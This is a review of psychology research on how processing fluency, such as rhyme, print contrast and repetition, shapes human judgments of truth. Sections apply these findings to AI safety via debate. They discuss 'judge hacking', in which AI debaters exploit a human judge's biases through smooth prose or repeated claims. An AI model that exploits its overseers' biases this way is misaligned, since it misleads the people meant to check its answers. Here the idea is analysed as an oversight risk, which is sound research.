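# Processing fluency and presentation cues in human judgments of truth

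## What processing fluency is and why it matters when people judge arguments

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in a piece of information. Psychologists study it because people use that feeling to make other judgments, including whether a claim is true. In many experiments, people have rated a claim as truer when the print was clear, when the words rhymed or when they had seen or heard the claim before, although none of these affects whether it is true. The effect of repetition is dependable, but several of the others shrank or failed to appear when researchers reran the experiments with more people. Fluency has also become relevant to artificial intelligence, because in one proposed method of supervising AI systems, people judge arguments between the systems.

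The sayings "Woes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies" make the same claim, but the rhyme makes the first read more smoothly. This should not affect judgments of how accurately each saying describes human behaviour, since any evidence for one version is evidence for the other. To test whether it does, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, collected fifty rhyming sayings from dictionaries of proverbs and aphorisms, replaced a rhyming word in each with a synonym, and kept the thirty sets in which none of their pilot readers saw a difference in meaning. The students in the experiment rated the rhyming versions as more accurate, yet when the researchers then asked whether sayings that rhyme are more accurate than sayings that do not, all 60 said no.

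### Forms of ease

Perceptual fluency is the ease of seeing or hearing words. Dark print on a pale background raises it, as does a speaker's familiar accent. Conceptual fluency is the ease of understanding what the words mean, and it is higher when the message is simple or the reader already knows something about the topic. Repeating a sentence raises both kinds. To isolate conceptual fluency, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, repeated facts in different words. For example, people who had read "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" later read the same fact in a new sentence.

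People readily notice when something is easy or difficult to process, but they are poor at telling why. Schwarz (2018) points out in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* that a text may be hard to follow because the reader is tired, the lighting is poor, or the arguments are incoherent. Only incoherence is a fault in the text itself. Psychologists disagree about why the feeling of ease or difficulty affects judgments of truth.

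A presentation cue is a feature of how a claim is presented that provides no evidence about whether the claim is true. Font, print contrast and rhyme normally qualify, but this depends on the setting. If a reliable encyclopedia always used one font and a gossip magazine always used another, font would be evidence about whether a claim was true, so it would no longer be a presentation cue.

### The standard experiment

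Much of the evidence comes from studies that vary how a statement is presented without changing its meaning. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019) used this design in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, a registered report, which means that a journal reviewed and accepted the study's plan before the researchers collected any data. They started with 52 plausible trivia statements on subjects such as history, geography and science, half of them true and half false. Few participants could be expected to know the answers. Each statement had two versions, one with a concrete verb ("The Roe River flows into the Missouri River") and one more abstract ("The Roe River is a tributary of the Missouri River"). Other researchers keep the wording fixed and vary the print or the speaker's accent.

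The researchers then made two questionnaires. Each mixed concrete and abstract statements, and a statement that was concrete in one was abstract in the other. Each participant received only one questionnaire, so nobody saw both versions of the same statement. Some statements sound more likely than others, but about half the participants rated each version of every statement, so these differences cancel out when the concrete and abstract versions are compared.

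Participants rated the truth of each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). They then went through the list again and marked any statements they already knew to be true or false, and the researchers left those ratings out of the main analysis. The main result is each participant's average rating for the concrete statements minus their average for the abstract ones.

Half of the statements in each version are true, so relying on the version doesn't make a participant's judgments more accurate. The version's cue validity, meaning how well a cue predicts truth in a given environment, is zero by design.

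People rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Experiments on this effect need an extra phase at the start. Vogel and colleagues showed people 28 statements and asked how interesting each one was, which got them to read the statements without judging their truth. In the test phase, they mixed paraphrases of those 28 statements with 28 new ones.

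This design makes presentation more likely to affect judgments. Participants do not know the answers, read no arguments and hear from no opponent, so even a faint feeling of ease can influence them when they have little else to go on. The easy and hard versions also usually appear in the same list, and Schwarz notes that people respond more strongly to ease when it changes from one item to the next.

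### Measures of effect size

The simplest way to report an effect is in raw scale points. Standardised measures divide the difference by a measure of spread, which lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but there are several measures of spread to choose from. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, shows how much the choice matters with ten invented pairs of film ratings on a ten-point scale, in which one film averages 8.7 and the other 7.7.

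| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 8.7 minus 7.7 | 1.00 point |
| d | Difference divided by the typical spread of ratings for one film (about 0.89) | 1.13 |
| g | d with a small downward correction for small samples | 1.08 |
| dz | Difference divided by the spread of the ten personal differences (0.67) | 1.50 |
| Partial eta squared | Variation due to the effect, divided by that variation plus leftover error | .26 with separate groups, .71 with the same people |

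The value of d describes how far apart the two sets of ratings are, and it suits cases where different people rated each film. If the same ten people rated both films, dz describes how consistent the difference between each person's two ratings is. Six of the ten preferred the first film by exactly one point, so the differences vary little and dz is higher than d. When the two sets of ratings have equal spread, dz equals d divided by √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between a person's two ratings, so dz is larger than d when r is above 0.5 and smaller when r is below it.

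Psychologists often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The matching values for eta squared are .01, .06 and .14. Lakens warns against applying these labels rigidly. They also fit badly when the same people rate both versions, as shown by the jump from .26 to .71 on identical ratings.

### From an average to a single verdict

A sizeable dz can come from a very small effect on any one judgment. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, demonstrated this with data from 1,020 people who had each decided, for 420 words, whether a string of letters was a real word. People responded about 16 milliseconds faster when a similar-looking string was flashed just beforehand than when a dissimilar one was. When Brysbaert and Stevens averaged each person's times over only 20 of the words, the standardised effect was .19. With all 420 it was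 .87. (They label these figures d, but they are dz values in the terms above.) Averaging over more words cancels out more of the random variation within each person, which shrinks the denominator of dz but leaves the numerator, the speed-up, unchanged. Relative to the spread of single responses, the effect was only about .087.

The same arithmetic works for truth ratings. In the first experiment by Vogel and colleagues, 132 people rated the truth of 28 statements in high-contrast print and 28 in low-contrast print. The average ratings were 4.36 and 4.26, respectively, on a six-point scale, a difference of 0.10 points. The partial eta squared was .06, which would count as medium by the usual labels. Dividing the reported F of 8.37 by the number of people and taking the square root gives a dz of about 0.25.

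We can use the dz of 0.25 to estimate the effect of print contrast on a single rating. With an average difference of 0.10, it implies that the differences for individual people had a spread of about 0.40 points. Each person's difference compares two averages of 28 ratings, so if random variation in single ratings produced all of that spread, one rating varies by about 0.40 × √14, or 1.5 points. The effect of print contrast is then roughly 0.07 of the spread of a single rating. If people would call a statement true exactly half the time in low-contrast print, and the variation is bell-shaped, high-contrast print would raise that to just under 53 times in 100. The change would be smaller for a less finely balanced statement. This rough estimate assumes that print contrast affects everyone equally, but a change of about three judgments in a hundred describes the effect on one person's single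 decision better than the label "medium" does.

### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a method for tasks that are too complicated for a human to check directly. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge only has to decide which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, and training rewards winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system answers Alaska while the other answers Bali. The first system objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because each system has a reason to expose the worst flaw in the other's answer, the judge can follow that one line of argument to a point simple enough to settle, without surveying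 every fact about both places.

The hope that the correct side wins rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this is true in a particular setting as a question for experiments. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises the worry that on less clear-cut questions, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. Researchers now call it judge hacking when an AI system learns to exploit a judge's biases.

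This worry matters because human judges of debates still make many mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people picked the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate between AI systems and 57.6% of the time afterwards, so more than four in ten verdicts were still wrong. Carro and colleagues varied the judges and the rules of the debate but not the debaters' style, so their results don't show how many of those errors had to do with presentation.

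If smoother prose wins debates, training will reward either side for writing it. Whether this lets the side with the worse case win depends on how much style affects the verdict relative to the arguments, and on whether the system defending the correct answer can write just as smoothly.

### Helpful clarity and empty ease

A judge should welcome some kinds of processing ease. Irving and colleagues expect that, in ideal play, both systems would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A debater that defines its terms, puts its steps in order and works through an example makes its text easier to process and its mistakes easier to find. This clarity helps a sound argument and should hurt an unsound one. Difficulty can also be a valid warning sign because, as Schwarz observes, self-contradictory material is harder to process than coherent material.

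Rhyme can make a saying more believable without making it seem easier to understand. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh had readers rate each saying for accuracy and comprehensibility. Readers rated the rhyming versions as more accurate, but every version scored about 7 on a nine-point scale for comprehensibility, whether or not it rhymed.

Researchers can separate the two kinds of ease by comparing their effects on true and false claims. In *Judging Truth*, Brashier and Marsh distinguish a general bias towards answering "true" from the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Ease that doesn't improve understanding adds to the bias, because it makes true and false claims alike more believable. Clarity that helps readers understand should improve their ability to tell the two apart. Experiments with bare trivia can hardly detect that benefit, since a one-line statement about the Roe River contains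 no reasoning to understand better. The finding that easy-to-read print raises belief in trivia is therefore a weak reason to want AI debaters to write badly.

Some changes affect both style and content, so they are not presentation cues in the strict sense. For example, a debater can make an argument easier to follow by leaving out a qualification that the conclusion needs. The judge then has a more readable text but less evidence, and has to rely on the opposing system to supply the missing qualification.

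## Theories of why easy processing makes a claim seem true

Most theories of why people believe claims that are easy to process start from the feeling of ease and differ over what people take it to mean. The referential theory instead treats ease as a by-product of whatever makes the claim seem true. More than one of these theories could be right, since repetition, clear print and rhyme may affect belief in different ways.

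### Ease mistaken for familiarity

One explanation is that readers mistake ease for familiarity. People process things more easily when they have met them before, so a reader who finds a sentence easy to read may conclude that they have seen it somewhere and that it is probably true. Psychologists call this misattribution when the ease came from something else, such as dark print. If this explanation is right, people should rate claims that feel familiar as truer, even when they have never seen them before.

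An experiment in Portugal fits this prediction. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, asked 47 students which statements they recognised from the opening phase. The students had judged true 65% of the statements they thought were old and 46% of those they thought were new, regardless of which they had actually seen. But the link could also run the other way, since a statement may seem familiar because it sounds true.

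Misattribution should weaken once people notice where the ease comes from. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, warned some participants about the illusory truth effect and asked them to prevent it. In the first experiment, they also advised these participants to consider whether each statement had already appeared in the study. The warnings reduced the effect.

The feeling of ease can't fully explain why repeated claims seem truer. In *Truth by Repetition … without repetition*, Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach found that people rated statements as truer when researchers only told them about a repetition they had not experienced. Those statements were no easier to process, so people could not have mistaken ease for a sign of truth. A belief that often-repeated claims tend to be true would explain the result better.

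### Ease as a pleasant feeling

Easy processing is mildly pleasant, and a reader may mistake the pleasure for a feeling about the claim. In *Is it all about the feeling?*, Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021) reasoned that the illusory truth effect should shrink if people had another explanation for this pleasure. They told one group, falsely, that images too brief to notice could be affecting their mood. That group showed a smaller effect than the others.

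Their other experiment gave weaker support. A happy, sad or neutral face flashed for 17 milliseconds between each statement and the truth judgment. Sad faces reduced the effect of repetition a week after the first reading, but not ten minutes after it.

If easy processing makes claims seem true because it feels pleasant, it should also make people less willing to give an unfavourable answer, such as calling a statement fake news. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, tested this by showing 49 people 20 statements for two and a half seconds each, then asking whether these and 20 new statements had circulated as fake news on social media. People said yes to 52% of the repeated statements and 42% of the new ones, and a larger second experiment showed the same pattern.

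In a third experiment, Corneille and colleagues asked whether statements were false, without mentioning social media, and people said yes less often to the repeated ones. Repetition had made people more likely to answer "fake news" when social media was mentioned, so ease does not seem to simply strengthen whatever answer the question suggests. Corneille and colleagues explain the difference by what people expect in each setting. People expect most of what they hear to be true, but they have learned that false stories spread widely on social media.

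### Ease as a learned cue to truth

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn from experience that true claims tend to be easier to process, and use ease as a clue to truth. Such a link is plausible because people mostly say things they believe, and a fact has one true version but many possible false ones. If most people give the correct date for an invention and the rest make different mistakes, a listener hears the correct date most often.

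If people learned to associate easy processing with truth, they should also be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach tested this by having participants sort very easy statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", into true and false, with feedback on each answer. Every true statement appeared in low contrast and every false one in high contrast. When participants then judged difficult statements without feedback, they called the low-contrast ones true more often. In a further experiment, Unkelbach used the same training but varied repetition instead of contrast in the test. Participants judged repeated statements to be less true than new ones. Training with contrast had changed how repetition affected their judgments, as one would expect if high contrast and repetition produce the same feeling of ease.

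Silva and colleagues suspected that this transfer depended on the test, in which only repetition varied, so participants had nothing else to apply the lesson to. In their own version, half of the repeated statements and half of the new ones appeared in high contrast, and the rest in low contrast. Of the 47 students, 26 had learned that high contrast went with truth and 21 that it went with falsehood. The table shows the percentage of difficult statements that they called true, averaged over true and false statements.

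| What training taught | Repeated, high contrast | Repeated, low contrast | New, high contrast | New, low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High contrast goes with truth | 63 | 56 | 54 | 49 |
| High contrast goes with falsehood | 70 | 78 | 55 | 60 |

The students who had learned that high contrast meant falsehood trusted low-contrast statements more, but this reversal did not carry over to repetition. They still favoured repeated statements over new ones, by about 16 percentage points, compared with about 8 in the other group.

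In another experiment with 45 students, Silva and colleagues tried to reverse the repetition effect. In one group's training, every repeated statement was false and every new one was true. In the test, these students still called 62% of repeated statements true, compared with 54% of new ones. Students who had trained with contrast did show a reversal, calling 46% of high-contrast statements true and 51% of low-contrast ones. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = .039), and both experiments were small, so longer training may still reverse the repetition effect. The results are nevertheless evidence against the idea that all kinds of ease produce the same feeling, with a single learned meaning.

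Silva and colleagues suggest that sixty practice questions can't easily undo what people learn from a lifetime of hearing true things repeated. They also suggest that participants may keep the original link between ease and truth and only add a rule for getting the right answers in that particular task. If so, even Unkelbach's reversal is weaker evidence of how people interpret the feeling of ease outside the laboratory.

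Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014) argue in *When Fluency Signals Truth* that people can also learn how far to rely on ease. In their first experiment, 88 students judged 56 obscure facts printed in colours that were easy or hard to read. All the facts were true, but the researchers rigged the feedback. Some students were always told they were correct when they called a readable statement true or a hard-to-read one false. For the rest, the feedback was unrelated to readability. Across five experiments, people relied on ease more when doing so had worked before. The researchers chose obscure facts because people in Unkelbach's training could have answered from knowledge, which makes it hard to tell how much they used contrast at that stage.

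Unkelbach and Stahl present a mathematical model in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*. In their analysis, repetition automatically makes a claim easier to process, but people can change how they interpret that ease.

The learned-cue theory also requires that true claims feel easier to process than false ones. Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues (2021), in *Truth feels easy*, tested this in five experiments with 712 people in total. Participants found true statements easier to read than false ones, and correct calculations easier to read and to listen to than incorrect ones. But in one of the experiments, a preregistered replication with a large sample, true statements were no easier to read than false ones when participants did not know whether they were true, so ease matched what people believed rather than what was true.

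This finding supports the theory because people regularly experience ease together with what they take to be truth, which is enough for them to learn to associate the two. But it also shows that ease has limited use as a cue. People need a cue most when they don't know the answer, and Nahon and colleagues found that in that case true claims were no easier to process than false ones. A claim may feel easy only because it agrees with what the reader already thinks.

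### How much ease should count

Bayes' theorem gives the weight that a cue deserves. Suppose that half of all claims are true, and that 70% of true claims and 50% of false ones are easy to read. The probability that an easy claim is true is then

P(true | easy) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58.

In a batch of 100 true and 100 false claims, 120 would be easy to read, and 70 of those (58.3%) would be true. Of the 80 hard ones, 30 (37.5%) would be true. Ease has a little cue validity in this environment, since it multiplies the odds of truth by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4.

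If people who write false claims polish them until 70% are also easy to read, the batch has 140 easy claims, of which 70 are true. Easy and hard claims then each have a 50% chance of being true, so ease no longer helps readers tell true claims from false ones. A reader who kept to the old habit would wrongly give easy claims a 58% chance and hard ones 37.5%.

Brashier and Marsh argue that people lean towards accepting claims before any feeling affects their judgment, because most claims they meet are true. If 80% of claims were true, an easy one would have an 85% chance of being true under the original figures, and nearly all of that confidence would come from the base rate.

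Similar reasoning can justify believing repeated claims. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (Orchinik, Rand and Bhui, 2024) models a source that draws its statements from z possible true ones and w possible false ones. In a simplified version of the model, the source is α times as likely to pick any particular true statement as any particular false one, where α is its credibility. Each draw then produces a given true statement with probability α/(zα + w) and a given false one with probability 1/(zα + w). The ratio of these probabilities is α, so each appearance of a statement multiplies the odds that it is true by α.

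Suppose a statement starts at even odds of being true, and each appearance in a source multiplies those odds by α. With α = 2, the statement has a 67% chance of being true after one appearance and an 80% chance after two. With α = 1, the probability stays at 50% however often the statement appears, and with α = 0.5 it falls to 33% and then 20%. Repetition matters only if the source sometimes makes mistakes, because one appearance in a source that never erred would settle the question.

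Orchinik and colleagues tested the prediction about credibility with nearly 5,000 people, who first saw 16 news headlines, of which 12 were true for one group and only 4 for the other. Everyone then rated how much they believed 18 headlines, six of them repeated. According to the later version of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, repetition raised belief much less in the group that had seen mostly false headlines, and most people in that group showed no illusory truth effect.

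The mathematical argument assumes that each appearance of a claim is independent of the others. If one source repeats a claim five times, or five people copy it from the same post, the later appearances add little or no evidence that it is true. In the usual laboratory experiment, repetition adds none, because the researchers choose at random which statements to repeat.

### Surprise at unexpected ease

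Some psychologists think people respond to ease mainly when they didn't expect it, a view called the discrepancy-attribution account. In a memory experiment by Whittlesea and Williams (1998), people read aloud real words and invented ones, including "phrawg", which looks odd but sounds like "frog". They wrongly "recognised" invented words like this more often than real ones, even though they processed the real words faster. A gap between how hard a word looked and how easily people read it can explain this result, while the amount of ease alone can't.

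The account predicts that clear print should affect judgments of truth most when it follows unclear print. Scholl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke in which print contrast affected these judgments only when it differed from what readers had come to expect. Repetition seems to work similarly. Stump, Rummel and Voss describe a study in which it raised truth ratings only when repeated and new statements appeared together.

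A reader surprised by how easy a text is to read might believe it more, or might suspect a sales pitch. The surprise account explains when ease will affect a judgment, but it needs something like the learned-cue theory to explain why ease would increase belief.

### Matching links in memory

Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, propose that a statement seems truer when it brings more references to mind and those references fit together better. The references are what the reader has stored in memory about the statement's elements. For a sentence about the Roe River, they might concern rivers, Montana or the Missouri. Reading a sentence once links its references, so they already fit together at the second reading. These links also make the sentence easier to process, but in their account that ease isn't what makes it seem true.

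The theory predicts that repeating some statements should make related new ones seem truer. In one of Unkelbach and Rom's five experiments, people were more likely to believe new statements that shared references with earlier ones. *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* (Zhou and Ding, 2025) extended this to conclusions that follow from what people have read. For example, someone who has read that lake A is larger than lake B, and that B is larger than C, has links between the lakes that support the new claim that A is larger than C.

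These results show that familiar wording can't be the only cause. Conceptual fluency could still explain them, because ideas that someone has just thought about are also easier to think about again. The theory also explains little about presentation cues such as contrast and rhyme, since darker print, for example, doesn't give a reader new links between rivers.

### Beauty and relevance

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh named the Keats heuristic after the poet's line that beauty is truth. According to this heuristic, people who can't easily check a saying judge its truth partly by how pleasing it sounds. That would explain why readers in their study found rhyming sayings more accurate but no easier to understand. Alternatively, ease of processing may make a text seem both beautiful and true, without people inferring one from the other.

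Vogel and colleagues found that print contrast had the larger effect on ratings of beauty, while repeated content had the larger effect on ratings of truth. This is evidence against the idea that people generally infer truth from beauty, because whichever affected beauty more should then also have affected truth more. Rhyme may still work in the way McGlone and Tofighbakhsh propose, since the sound of a saying is a more noticeable kind of beauty than the colour of its letters.

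Vogel and colleagues propose the fluency-specificity hypothesis to explain their result. It holds that people can tell different kinds of ease apart and rely mainly on the kind that seems relevant to the question. Because truth concerns content, conceptual fluency should affect judgments of truth more than perceptual fluency does. The hypothesis would also explain why the students in Silva's experiment treated contrast and repetition as separate cues once they saw both vary.

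Instructions can change which cues seem relevant. In an earlier study by Whittlesea, which Vogel and colleagues discuss, people judged whether words were related in meaning. The visual clarity of the words did not affect these judgments until the experimenter told participants that visual features were relevant. The hypothesis also describes a difference of degree, because print contrast did shift truth ratings slightly in Vogel's data.

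### What repetition changes during a decision

Truth ratings alone can't show which part of a judgment has changed, but response times help. A diffusion model treats a choice between "true" and "false" as a running total of noisy evidence that drifts between two boundaries. The person answers "true" when the total reaches one boundary and "false" when it reaches the other. Three quantities in the model matter here:

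- Nondecision time covers reading the statement and pressing the key.
- The starting point can lie closer to one boundary, which represents a bias towards that answer.
- The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards one answer.

Nondecision time, bias and drift rate each affect the pattern of answers and response times differently, so researchers can estimate them separately. A shorter nondecision time makes all answers faster without changing which answer the person gives. A bias matters most when the evidence is weak, because strong evidence can overcome it. A higher drift rate towards "true" has the same effect as better evidence for the statement.

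In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to the judgments of 75 people. Each person judged new and repeated statements, some ten minutes after the first reading and some a week later. Repetition shortened nondecision time, moved people's starting point towards "true" and sped up the build-up of evidence for that answer. All three effects were weaker after a week.

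Reading and deciding overlap in that design, so Stump and colleagues tried to separate them in a second experiment with 81 people. Participants read a new or repeated question and then judged a one-word answer to it. They read repeated questions faster. When the researchers modelled only the time after the answer appeared, they still found the bias towards "true" but not the faster build-up of evidence. The faster build-up returned when they included reading time, which suggests that people begin to weigh a repeated claim while they are still reading.

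No single theory explains all of these findings. Faster reading fits perceptual fluency, and faster build-up of evidence fits either conceptual fluency or the ready-made links of the referential theory. A bias towards "true" fits a learned habit of trusting what feels easy. Because the study varied only repetition, it can't show whether clear print or rhyme works through the same stages.

### Two polished, opposed arguments

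Psychologists tested these theories mostly on single sentences, so applying them to a judge in an AI debate takes some extrapolation. The learned-cue theory at least allows a calculation. Keep the earlier figures, in which 70% of correct arguments and 50% of incorrect ones are easy to read, and let exactly one of two debaters be right. If both arguments are easy, ease favours neither side and the chance stays at 50%. If only one is easy, the chance that it is the correct one rises to

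(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 70%,

assuming that the ease of one argument doesn't depend on the ease of the other once it is settled which is correct. A judge with this habit would therefore lean heavily against the only clumsy writer. If both systems can polish any argument, the 70% is unjustified. The experiments by Scholl and colleagues suggest that feedback could teach a judge this, but AI debate is meant for questions on which reliable feedback is scarce.

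On the familiarity account, polish also gives neither debater an advantage when both are equally polished, and the danger is repetition within the debate. A debater could gain by restating its conclusion in every turn, or by getting its opponent to quote it. The rational model does not justify the judge being swayed by this repetition. A debater that has to defend one answer will repeat it whether or not it is true, so hearing it again is not new evidence.

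Pleasant feelings should also cancel out, and should matter less if the judge attributes them to skilful writing. Discrepancy attribution predicts that a judge who reads only smooth arguments will stop responding to smoothness. A passage that is hard to read would then stand out, even if it was hard to read only because its point was difficult.

Under the referential theory, style matters less and the judge's existing beliefs matter more. The debater whose claims connect with what the judge already believes has the advantage, however well the other side writes. This helps a correct answer when the judge understands the subject, but it also helps a wrong answer that matches a common misconception.

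The Keats heuristic and fluency specificity differ most clearly in what they predict about eloquence. If people take beauty for truth, good phrasing can lead them to prefer one of two arguments that are equally easy to understand. If only relevant ease of processing affects judgment, phrasing and typeface should have little effect, and people will favour whichever argument is easier to grasp. This helps the correct side when its case is simple, but hurts it when the correct answer takes longer to explain.

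## Experiments on how a claim looks and sounds

Researchers can make a sentence harder to read without changing its words, which lets them test whether ease of reading alone affects belief. Early experiments found that people believed easy-to-read claims slightly more, but two recent ones found no difference. Studies of accents, names and photographs have also had mixed results. Judging by the photograph studies, one reason may be that a cue affects only people who also see claims without it.

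### Clear and faint print

In the best-known experiment on print, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a computer screen. Half named well-known cities and half obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students called the clear statements true more often than chance would predict, and the faint ones about as often as chance.

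The difference was small. Silva and colleagues later put it at d = 0.13. If this is a within-person effect size (dz), multiplying it by the square root of the sample size, 229, gives a t value of about 2.0, which barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. A replication would need about 460 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

Ease of reading may not be the only reason for the result. People who can't quite make out a statement have to guess, and guessing would also produce answers at chance level. To attribute the result to the feeling of difficulty, researchers need to use print that is faint but still fully legible.

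In 2006, Parks and Toth varied the lettering instead of the colour. According to Silva and colleagues, the main effects were not significant, and the reported effect (d = 0.12) was an interaction, meaning that the influence of the lettering depended on another factor in the experiment. Other researchers still often cite the work as evidence that an easy-to-read font makes a claim seem truer. Parks and Toth also found that people gave higher truth ratings to statements that felt more familiar. This fits the theory that readers mistake ease for familiarity, but again, the statements may have felt familiar because they seemed true.

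Two years later, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke found that contrast affected belief only when it was unexpected. As Wänke and Hansen (2015) describe in *Relative Processing Fluency*, people read a series of statements at one level of contrast, then a statement at either the same level or the other one. Silva and colleagues give the effect size as d = 0.51, about four times the figure for the city statements.

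Wänke and Hansen give two reasons why people might respond to changes in ease. A change is easier to notice than a constant level, and it may signal that the situation has changed and needs to be reassessed. They also note that most experiments can't separate the effect of the level of ease from the effect of a change in ease, since a text in a difficult font is both hard to read and harder than the reader expected. Other researchers found a similar pattern in moral judgments. People objected less to descriptions such as "A family eats its dead dog" when these appeared in high contrast after a run of low-contrast descriptions, but not when the contrast stayed the same.

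### Contrast compared with repetition

Vogel and colleagues varied contrast and repetition within the same list so they could compare the two effects directly. They recruited 264 people online for their first experiment. Half rated how true each statement was, and the other half rated how pretty it looked, both on six-point scales. Each statement appeared in a random pair of text and background colours. They measured contrast with a ratio from web accessibility guidelines, where black text on white scores 21. Low-contrast pairs scored below 1.5 and high-contrast pairs above 4.5.

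People who only had to rate beauty might have stopped reading the statements, in which case repeated content could not have affected them. To prevent this, Vogel and colleagues ran a second experiment with 102 people. Each statement stayed on the screen for five seconds, and participants learned whether to rate its truth or its beauty only after it disappeared.

| Rating and cue | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
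|---|---|---|
| Truth, low to high contrast | 4.26 to 4.36 (+0.10) | 4.08 to 4.32 (+0.24) |
| Truth, new to repeated content | 4.09 to 4.52 (+0.43) | 3.79 to 4.61 (+0.82) |
| Beauty, low to high contrast | 3.44 to 4.44 (+1.00) | 2.82 to 4.10 (+1.28) |
| Beauty, new to repeated content | No significant effect | 3.38 to 3.54 (+0.16) |

In both experiments, repetition raised truth ratings more than three times as much as contrast did, though the contrast effect was also statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the contrast effect, calculated from the reported F values, is about 0.03 to 0.17 points in the first experiment and 0.12 to 0.36 points in the second.

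The time limit may have contributed to the larger effect in the second experiment. Some people may not have finished reading the faintest statements in five seconds, and guesses are likely to fall near 3.5, the middle of the scale. Since the average truth rating was above 4, such guesses would have lowered the ratings for faint print even if nobody took difficulty in reading a statement as a sign that it was false.

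The contrast changed people's beauty ratings by a full point or more, so its small effect on judgments of truth can't be explained by people hardly noticing it. But this doesn't show that ease of understanding always matters more to belief than ease of seeing. A reviewer of *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Borst, 2026) objected to that general conclusion, arguing that to support it, researchers would first have to adjust the print and the repetition until both produced the same feeling of ease.

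In practice, the size of the effect matters more than this dispute. Text with a contrast ratio below 1.5 is far fainter than anything a competent publisher would print. Replacing it with readable text raised truth ratings by 0.10 to 0.24 points on a six-point scale, so the difference between two legible designs should have an even smaller effect.

### Two studies that found no effect

In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) followed up the experiment by Hansen and colleagues with two online studies. They preregistered one of them, recording their plan before collecting the data. As in the original experiment, statements appeared in runs of high or low contrast. Aktepe and Heck also varied the length of the runs, because a longer run should make readers expect the same contrast more strongly and be more surprised when it changes.

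People did not rate high-contrast statements as truer than low-contrast ones, and a sudden change in contrast made no difference either. They did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the faint print had made reading harder, although reading speed is only an indirect measure of how easy something feels. The lack of an effect on belief is therefore more informative than it would be if both kinds of print had been equally easy to read.

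Aktepe and Heck then combined their two studies with the published ones in a meta-analysis, and concluded that the effect of contrast on truth ratings may be less robust than researchers had thought. The evidence as a whole is consistent with a small effect that appears only in some conditions, or with no general effect. It doesn't support the common claim that clear print reliably makes statements more believable.

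### Why the results differ

Studies have defined "high contrast" differently. Silva and colleagues used the same colour values as Unkelbach, showing high-contrast statements in medium red or blue on white. Under the formula in the accessibility guidelines, these colours have contrast ratios of about 2.7 and 4.2 on a standard screen. Vogel and colleagues would have counted neither as high contrast. The low-contrast versions have ratios of about 1.3, which Vogel and colleagues would also have counted as low.

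These ratios describe only the colours that the researchers specified. Silva and colleagues recorded the colour settings but did not measure the colours on their monitors, and they recommend that future studies do so. The problem is greater online, where participants use their own screens in different lighting. Schwarz (2021) adds that contrast depends on the reader's colour vision. Differences between screens could weaken an effect, but they do not fully explain the results of Aktepe and Heck, who included a colour calibration step in one condition and still found that people read high-contrast text faster.

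Vogel and colleagues suggest another possibility, that contrast matters mainly when people have no better cue. Their participants could also rely on repeated content, whereas people in many earlier studies experienced only one source of ease. They call for experiments that compare the same cue alone and alongside others. However, Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018), in *Experiential fluency and declarative advice jointly inform judgments of truth*, found that ease still influenced people who also had explicit advice about the statements. Competition between cues is also unlikely to explain Aktepe and Heck's null results, because their studies focused on contrast and did not set it against repetition.

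Mood may also matter. In *The face of illusory truth*, Koch and Forgas used film clips to change people's mood, then asked them to judge statements that were more or less readable. Readability affected belief in people in a neutral mood but not in those in a negative one. This difference could explain some failures to find an effect, but researchers can test this only by choosing the mood in advance. They could defend almost any theory by looking afterwards for moods, screens or reading habits that might explain a failure.

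Silva and colleagues report some of the largest published effects, between d = 1.09 and d = 1.65 for contrast in one of Unkelbach's experiments. Those participants had just learned from feedback to use contrast as a guide, so the effects are not comparable with the others and provide little evidence of how much an untrained reader would rely on contrast.

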